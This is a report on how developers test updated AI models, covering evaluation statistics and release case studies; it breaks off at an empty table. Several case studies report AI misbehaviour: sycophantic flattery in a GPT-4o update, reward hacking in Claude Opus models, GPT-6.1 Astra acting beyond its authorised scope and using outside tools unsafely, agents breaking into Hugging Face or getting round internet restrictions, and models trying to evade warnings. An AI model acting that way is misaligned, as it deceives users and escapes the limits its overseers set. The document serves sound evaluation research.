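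An unnecessary full evaluation wastes money and delays a release, which the company notices immediately. A danger missed by a light check may do no harm for months and then do a great deal, much of it to people outside the company. Managers who consider only the losses they can see will therefore tend to test too little.

A full evaluation is worth its extra cost, *C*, when *p*(*f* − *l*)*L* > *C*. Here *p* is the probability that a change has made the model dangerous, *L* is the harm if nobody notices, and *f* and *l* are the probabilities that a full evaluation and a light check, respectively, would detect the danger.

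Suppose that *C* is $2 million, *L* is $1 billion, *f* is 95% and *l* is 75%. The full evaluation is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1%. For a prompt edit with a *p* of 0.01%, it would prevent $20,000 more expected harm than the light check. For months of reinforcement learning with a *p* of 5%, it would prevent $10 million more. If the developer publishes the weights and can't recall them, *L* might be ten times as large, which would lower the break-even *p* to 0.1%.

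These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *p* or *L* precisely. But the calculation supports triage for small, reversible changes and full evaluations for broad or irreversible ones. It also shows that triage depends heavily on *l*, the light check's chance of noticing a danger, which developers rarely know. They could learn something about it by fully evaluating a few randomly chosen updates that passed a light check. A few such audits couldn't prove that misses are rare, but even one miss would be good reason to re-examine the other updates that passed the same check.

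## Designing a light check and reading its results

A light check is more likely to detect a danger if developers choose tests whose results matched those of past full evaluations and run the old and new versions side by side. Developers also need to work out how large a change the tests could miss, because a result of "no difference" means little without that figure.

### Choosing the tests

A light check can't repeat the experts' work in a full evaluation, so it needs automated tests whose scores have risen and fallen with the experts' findings. The developer can look for such tests in its records. Suppose it has fully evaluated five models, and its experts found each one more useful for planning a cyberattack than the last. An automated test on which the five scored 20%, 31%, 38%, 52% and 60% would be a good choice. If all five had scored above 95%, the test would be a poor choice because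 the scores would be too close to distinguish the models.

Five models are a small sample, and test results can diverge from expert judgments as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, scored above Anthropic's marks on both automated CB-2 tests, although the company judged it to be below the CB-2 threshold. A low score on such a test is still reassuring, but the developer needs better evidence after a high one.

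A light check needs to test capability, propensity and safeguards and score each separately, because an average can hide a large change in one of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a check for fine-tuned models. In a preliminary run, a fine-tuned model's score on "self-interest" (whether it declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require) fell by about 18 points, but the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change.

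The tests should also resemble the way people use the product. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. If a product can use tools, some of its propensity tests have to involve tools.

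A developer can test its light check by running it on a model with a known fault. Kaplan trained versions of two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The Qwen model trained only on harmful answers scored 12 points lower on self-interest than a version trained on correct answers, and the check detected the difference clearly. Such experiments would give a developer a rough detection rate for its check, though only for faults similar to the ones it planted.

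A light check should also include a few open-ended tests to look for dangers nobody has thought of. The developer can ask the open questions that can reveal emergent misalignment, run long conversations between the model and a hostile simulated user, and have a person read a random sample of the model's replies. These tests won't produce a precise score, but they may uncover odd behavior that deserves a proper test. The developer can change them each time, as long as the rest of the check stays the same.

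### Running the baseline again

The developer should rerun the baseline alongside the new version instead of relying on the baseline's old scores. Both versions need the same scaffold, grader, token budget and settings, and preferably the same servers. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different server instances, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. An update that scores 3 points above the baseline's old result may therefore be no better than the baseline.

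Running the baseline twice shows how much of a difference is noise. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan ran the self-interest questions twice on each of 40 configurations. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

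The check also has to cover settings that users can change. Kaplan's Qwen model can either reason in writing before it answers or answer immediately. The table shows how the training on medical advice affected the model in each mode. The changes in self-interest score are relative to the version trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
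|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked much the same as the one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. Kaplan suggests that reasoning lets the model override its changed inclinations. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so there was no sign that the model was hiding bad intentions.

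This result comes from one small reasoning model, and larger models may behave differently. But operators often reduce reasoning to save time and money, and running the propensity tests in both modes adds little to the cost of a check.

### Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's

An update often combines a new model with a new scaffold. The developer can test all four combinations of old and new to find out how much each change contributes. Suppose the combinations score as follows on a cybersecurity test.

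| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 45 |
| New model | 52 | 63 |

The old model scores 40 with the old scaffold. Changing only the model adds 12 points, and changing only the scaffold adds 5. If these gains simply added up, the new model would score 57 with the new scaffold. It scores 63, so changing both together adds 6 points beyond the separate gains.

The release decision depends on the score of 63, but the developer can use the other scores to prepare for later changes. The new scaffold adds 11 points to the new model's score but only 5 to the old model's, so a better scaffold from outside the company might also add more to the new model than it would have to the old one. The developer may need a larger safety margin for such gains.

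The joint gain is harder to measure than either separate gain because it depends on four noisy scores. If each combination answered a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the joint gain, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be about 4.4 points, so a gain of 6 points could easily be luck. The estimate becomes more precise if all four combinations answer the same questions, preferably several times.

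### Comparing two versions question by question

Giving both versions the same questions helps most if the developer compares their answers question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the statistics of this method, called paired comparison. Suppose the old version answers 310 of 500 questions correctly (62%) and the new version answers 320 (64%). The table shows how their answers overlap.

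| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 285 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 155 |

The new version went from right to wrong on 5% of the questions and from wrong to right on 7%, for a net gain of 2 points. An unpaired analysis uses only the two totals, which gives a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.64 × 0.36/500), or about 3.1 points. That figure includes the chance that the new version got an easier set of questions, because the analysis treats the versions as if they had answered different ones.

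A paired analysis uses the differences on individual questions. If *g* is the share gained, *l* the share lost and *n* the number of questions, the standard error is √((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)/*n*). Here it is √((0.12 − 0.0004)/500), or about 1.5 points. The developer would need nearly four times as many questions to get the same precision from an unpaired analysis.

Both calculations assume the questions are independent. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Kaplan's check includes each self-interest question in six wordings, so the six count as one unit in the analysis.

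Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions. The first is usually larger, and averaging reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and a paired test on averaged results lowers it to between 2 and 4.

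Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, but Kaplan's behaviour tests showed a similar pattern. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove that randomness, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

Before running a check, a developer can calculate the smallest change it would probably detect. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions. Many safety tests are much smaller. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Refusals fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct medical advice, but an 8-point fall is too small for a test of that size to distinguish from chance.

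### Showing that a change is small enough

In the 500-question example, the paired 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. It includes zero, so there is no significant difference between the versions. This doesn't rule out a material change, since a gain of 4 points would also fit the data. A smaller test is even less likely to find a significant difference, and with 20 questions almost any update would pass. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point ("Detection is not certification") about claims that compressed models are as good as the originals.

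A better method is to set a margin in advance and pass the update only if the data rule out a larger change. Suppose the developer will accept a gain of up to 5 points. The developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured gain to get a one-sided 95% upper bound, and passes the update only if that bound is below 5 points.

| Analysis | Measured gain | Standard error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
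| Paired | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Pass |
| Unpaired | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.0 | Fail |

Both rows use the same answers and differ only in the analysis. An update that changed nothing would pass about half the time with the unpaired analysis and about 94% of the time with the paired one. Developers therefore have a practical reason to run a precise check, whereas under a rule based on "no significant difference", a less precise check makes passing easier.

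The bound limits how much the new version could have gained on capabilities or lost on refusals. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a test of this kind, a non-inferiority test, for showing that a candidate model isn't meaningfully worse than a reference model. If a change in either direction would matter, as it might for a quantized model supposed to match the original, the developer can run two one-sided tests and require both to pass.

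The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the models it compared fell into groups 30 to 48 points apart, which made 5 points negligible for someone choosing a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to safety. If a baseline scores 60 and the alert level is 70, a 5-point margin is half the distance to the alert level. For a harmful behaviour, a 5-point margin would let the rate rise from 1% to 6%.

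*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its data support instead of choosing one. In the example, that would be 4.5 points. Recording this number is useful because outside readers with a stricter standard can check the result against it. The developer should still fix its own pass mark beforehand.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, since they can make a trivial difference statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' results on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Paired tests found significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin. The paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

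### Rare behaviour

Some behaviour is serious even if it is rare. Suppose a new version deletes no user files in 300 trials. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a product that handled a million such tasks a day would delete files about 10,000 times a day. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean trials.

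Running ten tasks 30 times each would give weaker evidence than running 300 different tasks once each, because the fault might appear only in a situation that none of the ten involves.

Training on insecure code can cause faults this rare. Kaplan cites an experiment by Dickson (2025) in which nine open models fine-tuned on such code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the original models. A model with a 0.68% rate would have about a 13% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 300 trials. Even if it gave one or two, the developer would struggle to tell whether the rate had risen.

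The developer can make rare behaviour easier to study by creating conditions that make it more likely. For the file-deleting assistant, testers could give both versions an almost full disk and an urgent task that needs more space. If the old version deletes files in 2% of these trials and the new one in 10%, 300 trials of each would almost certainly reveal the difference. The results would show that the update had made the behaviour more likely under pressure, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

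### Running many tests at once

Suppose a light check has 20 test suites, and the developer investigates any score that changes significantly at the 5% level. If the update changed nothing and the suites are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A team that gets a false alarm after most updates will probably learn to ignore the alarms.

Statisticians often handle this with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The developer compares the smallest of the 20 *p*-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed.) The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but a real change in one suite then has to be much clearer to be detected.

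For a safety check, it may be better to rerun only the suites that raised an alarm, with new questions of the same kind. A false alarm has about a 5% chance of happening again, while a real change should reappear if the suite is large enough.

Margin tests have a different problem, because the update has to pass every one of them. An unchanged model passes the paired test in the 500-question example 94% of the time, so it would pass all 20 such tests only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 950 questions per suite, or enough repeated answers to give the same precision. A developer with a limited budget may do better with a few large suites than with many small ones.

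### Two checkpoints of one model on a simulated network

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, show how little evaluators can conclude from a few long runs. One test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

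Fisher's exact test is suited to such small numbers. It assumes that the checkpoints are equally capable and that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, then calculates how often the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6. This would happen about 37% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally capable, and they probably weren't. A rough 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 72, so the result would fail any sensible margin test. Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint was better. It finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first checkpoint had never finished it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the April version as much stronger than an earlier one,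 which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people had tested the earlier version.

Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability would take about 40 attempts by each checkpoint, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Counting completed steps provides more information without requiring more runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones", so a count of finished attacks would give it zero, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first Mythos checkpoint. Steps within one run depend on each other, though, so ten runs still provide only ten independent observations.

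### Shortened benchmarks

Some general benchmarks have more than 10,000 questions, and researchers have looked for ways to shorten them. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them. Their estimates were within about 2% of the full score on average.

The best version of their method borrows from the statistics of school exams. It uses earlier models' results to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it requires. The new model then answers the 100 chosen questions, and the method uses those answers to estimate the model's abilities and predict how it would do on the rest. The predicted probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−*α*·*θ* + *β*)), where *θ* stands for the model's abilities, *α* for the abilities the question requires and *β* for its difficulty.

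The predictions depend on the new model having much the same pattern of strengths as earlier ones, and fine-tuning can change that pattern. Polo and colleagues warn that a simpler method, which groups questions by which models got them right, can be unreliable for a model specialised in one field. *Anchor Points* (2023), an earlier paper on shortening benchmarks, also reports poor predictions for some models whose answers didn't follow the usual pattern.

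A change in general ability can cause similar problems. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers chose questions using weaker models and then tested the strongest 30% of models. All but one of the elaborate methods did worse than averaging results on a random sample of questions.

Even on the full benchmark, a large gain in one subject may barely change the overall score. Suppose 300 of 14,000 questions are about virology, and fine-tuning raises a model's score on those from 40% to 80%. The overall score rises by less than 1 point. A 100-question version would contain about two virology questions, too few to measure the gain.

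Short tests are also poor at separating similar models, and an updated model is usually similar to its baseline. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how often shortened benchmarks rank two models in the same order as the full version. With ten questions, no method matched the full version's order 80% of the time for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 questions, about half of the comparisons between eight-billion-parameter models were unreliable. Separating similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a carefully chosen one.

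A random sample is therefore safer for a light check, because it requires no assumptions about the new model's pattern of strengths and its error is easy to calculate. The developer can take a few hundred questions at random from each relevant subject and run the tests for dangerous fields in full.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a related method that skips whole benchmarks. It predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others and estimates how reliable each prediction is. A developer could use it to decide which tests to run first. But a predicted score can't replace a safety test after fine-tuning, because the test is meant to show whether the fine-tuned model departs from the usual pattern.

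### Saturated tests, leaked questions and changing graders

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can't measure further improvement. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cybersecurity suite on every attempt, even with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. If a developer used those six tasks as a light check, a more capable successor would get the same score. The developer can add harder tasks, lower the token limit, or record how many tokens each solution takes. It then has to run the baseline under the new conditions too.

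If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can memorise the answers and score higher without becoming more capable. A developer can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping them private. If the updated model gains 9 points over the baseline on the old questions but only 1 on the new ones, memorisation is the most likely explanation. Leaks can also hide a problem, because a model that has seen a refusal test in training may refuse those exact requests but comply with reworded ones.

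Many tests use another AI model as the grader, and its scoring can change if its provider updates it or the developer edits its instructions. If a stricter grader takes 4 points off every refusal score, a new version that would tie with the baseline under the same grader will score 4 points below the baseline's old result. Kaplan explains that a grader's errors cancel out when it makes the same ones for both versions, unless the change in behaviour is entirely of a kind the grader misses.

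The grader's errors don't cancel if they affect one version more than the other, as when Llama Guard misjudged the single-letter answers of fine-tuned models. A person should read a sample of the replies from each version. The developer can also keep a few hundred old replies with human labels and have the grader judge them again before each check. If its agreement with the labels drops from 98% to 93%, the grader has changed.

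### Comparing outputs and internals directly

A developer can also look for differences without deciding in advance which ones matter. To do this, the developer gives both versions a large sample of ordinary prompts and has people or another model compare the replies with the version labels removed. The comparison needs no answer key, so it can reveal changes that no existing test covers.

Some differences between the old and new versions will be noise. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If the old version disagrees with itself on 7% of prompts and with the new version on 9%, most of the disagreements are noise. But if the extra disagreements are mostly about medicine, and the developer had trained the model only on customer-service conversations, the developer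 should write a proper test for medical advice.

With access to the weights, researchers can compare the internals of the two versions, a method called model diffing. One common tool is a crosscoder, a smaller network trained on both models' internal activity as they process the same text. It breaks this activity into a shared list of patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Each pattern has one vector for the old model and one for the new. If the old model's vector is close to zero, the concept may be new.

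Crosscoders can produce both false positives and false negatives. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a standard crosscoder can label a concept as new when the old model already represented it with a different combination of patterns. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to pick up subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning, which are the changes a light check most needs to find.

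Researchers can check whether a pattern inside a model affects its behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern and seeing how the behaviour changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used this method, called steering, in comparisons of separately developed models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Without such a check, an internal difference only suggests that behaviour may have changed.

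Such hints can still be useful. Kaplan also measured how far each fine-tuned model's internal activity had shifted in directions associated with seven traits. In the Qwen model, these shifts grew steadily with the share of harmful training answers, but the model's answers with reasoning on hardly changed until that share reached 90%. A developer who saw the shifts would have had good reason to repeat the behaviour tests with reasoning off.

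## How updated models have been tested in practice

Developers seldom explain how they tested an update unless it goes wrong or they publish a system card for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have written enough about their updates since April 2025 to show which checks they ran and some of what those checks caught or missed.

### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

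OpenAI first explained the sycophantic GPT‑4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback and said almost nothing about testing. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trained and checked the update.

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

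Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Internal experts also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI trusted the user trial over its experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

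The trial was poor evidence on this point. In such trials OpenAI looks at, among other things, how often users give a thumbs-up, and it had just trained the model partly on thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well.

The experts' doubts are easier to interpret in hindsight. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and a company that held back every update that felt slightly odd would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested this impression quickly, for example by giving the old and new versions the same fifty bad business plans and counting how many each one praised.

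OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It would let some volunteers try updates early, and would explain the known limitations of minor updates as well as major ones.

In April 2025 OpenAI was researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT but hadn't made that work part of its release process. By the time of GPT-5.1, its standard safety tests covered emotional reliance and the model's responses to users who show signs of delusions or mania.

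The Sunday-night prompt was also a change to a live product, and OpenAI made it before it fully understood the problem. That seems right, because a month-long evaluation would have been pointless for a prompt that only had to last about two days.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organisation, said that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

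GPT-4.1 was a large improvement over GPT-4o in at least one field, software engineering. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 21.4 points higher on the SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model* quotes a reply on X from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety. He said GPT-4.1 had no new modalities (kinds of input or output) or ways of interacting with it, and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. He said the safety considerations were therefore "substantial" but different from those for frontier models.

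Heidecke's argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI has evaluated o3 and found its risks acceptable, a generally weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous, though it could still be better at one particular skill. The argument doesn't cover refusals or propensities, which can get worse in a model of any strength. For example, the GPT-4o update later that month made the model sycophantic, even though it wasn't a breakthrough in capability either.

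A company can test a model without publishing the results, so the missing system card didn't show that OpenAI had skipped any tests, but it left outsiders unable to check. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it partly answered this complaint by opening a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that gives its models' results on various safety benchmarks (McKay, *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*). Benchmark results are useful, but they don't explain why a company considers a release safe.

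OpenAI could decide for itself whether a model needed a report, because its policy applied to "frontier" models and the company defined which models those were. California's SB 53 now defines frontier models by training compute, so a developer can't avoid publishing a report just by saying that a new model is weaker than its best one.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the same week. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, he accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and he thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from one, so his complaint, like Bogen's, was mostly about disclosure.

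### Claude Opus 4.1 and a voluntary light check

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4, released that May. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) says the new model met neither condition for a full evaluation (a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements), so Anthropic didn't have to test it any further. Readers can easily check the second condition from the release dates, but they can't check the first because the company gave no estimate of effective compute.

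Anthropic ran a light check anyway, using only automated tests for the dangers its policy covers. It left out human trials, expert red-teaming and tests that earlier models had saturated. It also did no new testing with its government partners, and treated their assessments of Opus 4 as still relevant.

On single questions in English, Opus 4.1 gave harmful answers to 1.2% of harmful requests, down from 2.7% for Opus 4, and hardly ever refused a harmless request. To test behaviour, Anthropic had an AI agent built on Opus 4 hold 1,160 long simulated conversations with each model, starting from 290 scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also showed slightly more signs of suspecting a test, which Anthropic found concerning.

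The check found that reward hacking may have worsened. In reward hacking, a model meets the literal requirements of a task by cheating, for instance by writing a program that prints the expected answer without calculating it. The table shows how often each model cheated.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that tempt models to cheat, judged by an AI classifier | 9% | 12% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
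| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, with instructions not to cheat | 19% | 18% |
| First training environment | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 2% | 3% |
| Average | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The averages are identical, but Anthropic concluded from the separate results that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the company was right to report them.

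The capability tests were less precise. On a set of questions about novel biological engineering, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47. The margin of error on each score was 0.09, so the test could easily have missed a rise of several points. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. It did slightly better on some biology and AI research tasks and slightly worse on others.

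This imprecision mattered less than it would have for a model near a threshold. Anthropic had already given Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it gave Opus 4.1 the same ones, so the tests only had to show that Opus 4.1 was well below the next threshold up. Anthropic concluded that it was.

The addendum also corrected the baseline. In May, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible tasks when instructed not to, but the right figure was 19%. Anyone who compared Opus 4.1's 18% with the original 5% would have thought cheating had more than tripled. Anthropic (2025) corrected the Opus 4 system card on 2 September, four weeks after publishing the addendum.

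In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, the blogger thezvi thought it reasonable to exempt updates below some threshold from a full round of testing, and was glad that Anthropic had run the tests voluntarily. Anthropic's choice seems proportionate, but another company with the same policy could have released the model with no new tests of dangerous capabilities and still have followed that policy.

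### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to replace GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since early September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

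Most of the details come from other outlets' accounts of an interview Jain gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so might be unsafe.

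None of these reports gives a score, so it is hard to tell how serious the problems were. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes AFP as reporting that the model often ignored instructions and behaved unpredictably, which sounds much worse than Jain's description. Doing worse than GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily mean the model was worse than others OpenAI had released earlier.

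GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. This improvement may be connected to the fault, because training a model to persist through obstacles could also make it more willing to go past a limit set by the user. Jain said that the right balance was difficult to find. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, as OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

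OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour tests, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. A developer that tested only capability would have seen an upgrade and released it. It is unclear whether OpenAI acted because of that promise. It was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused some training after another agent got round its internet restrictions. The company describes GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case and hopes to build future models on the same base, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

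### GPT-6.1 Sol and the choice of baseline

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that comes close to GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also said it was better than GPT-6 Sol at reporting when a search tool was broken and at following explicit restrictions. The table gives two of the safety results reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

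| Model | Failures in a stress test of computer use | Attempts to get round a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

Compared with GPT-6 Sol, the new model is much safer on both measures. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it fails the stress test nearly twice as often and tries to get around warnings about a third more often. The comparison with Sol is the right one for measuring the update's effect, while the comparison with Astra is more useful to a customer considering a move from Astra to Sol to save money.

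GPT-6.1 Sol scored seven points higher than GPT-6 Sol on a test of computer use and more than doubled the older model's score on a set of scientific tasks. A more capable model may do more damage each time it ignores a warning, so a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm overall.

Anthropic used a different baseline again for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. It describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, but judged its risk partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it then offered to the general public. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and separately that Opus 5 had no new alignment properties of concern. Relying on the comparison with Fable 5 is sensible if that model's evaluation was sound and the comparison covered each dangerous field separately.

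### Which tests developers repeat for a point release

Two of Anthropic's ".1" releases, thirteen months apart, received very different amounts of testing. The table compares the Opus 4.1 check with the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

| Type of test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated biology tests | Rerun, apart from saturated ones | Rerun, with harder tests for the higher threshold |
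| Expert red-teaming | Left out | Done, with biologists and chemists |
| Studies with human participants | Left out | Done, including the crop-defence exercise |
| Automated tests of AI research | Reduced to the unsaturated tests in one of two suites | Left out, because recent models had saturated many of them |
| Outside evaluators | Carried over from Opus 4 | New work, including METR's on AI research |

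The difference makes sense because Anthropic had different questions about the two models. It expected Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4, so it looked for unexpectedly large changes. For Mythos 5.1, it had to decide whether the model could replace world-leading specialists in weapons work, which the automated tests couldn't settle.

OpenAI also varies how it reports point releases, sometimes adding to an existing system card and sometimes writing a new one. The table gives examples of what its reports cover.

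| Release | Form of report | Examples of tests or subjects covered |
|---|---|---|
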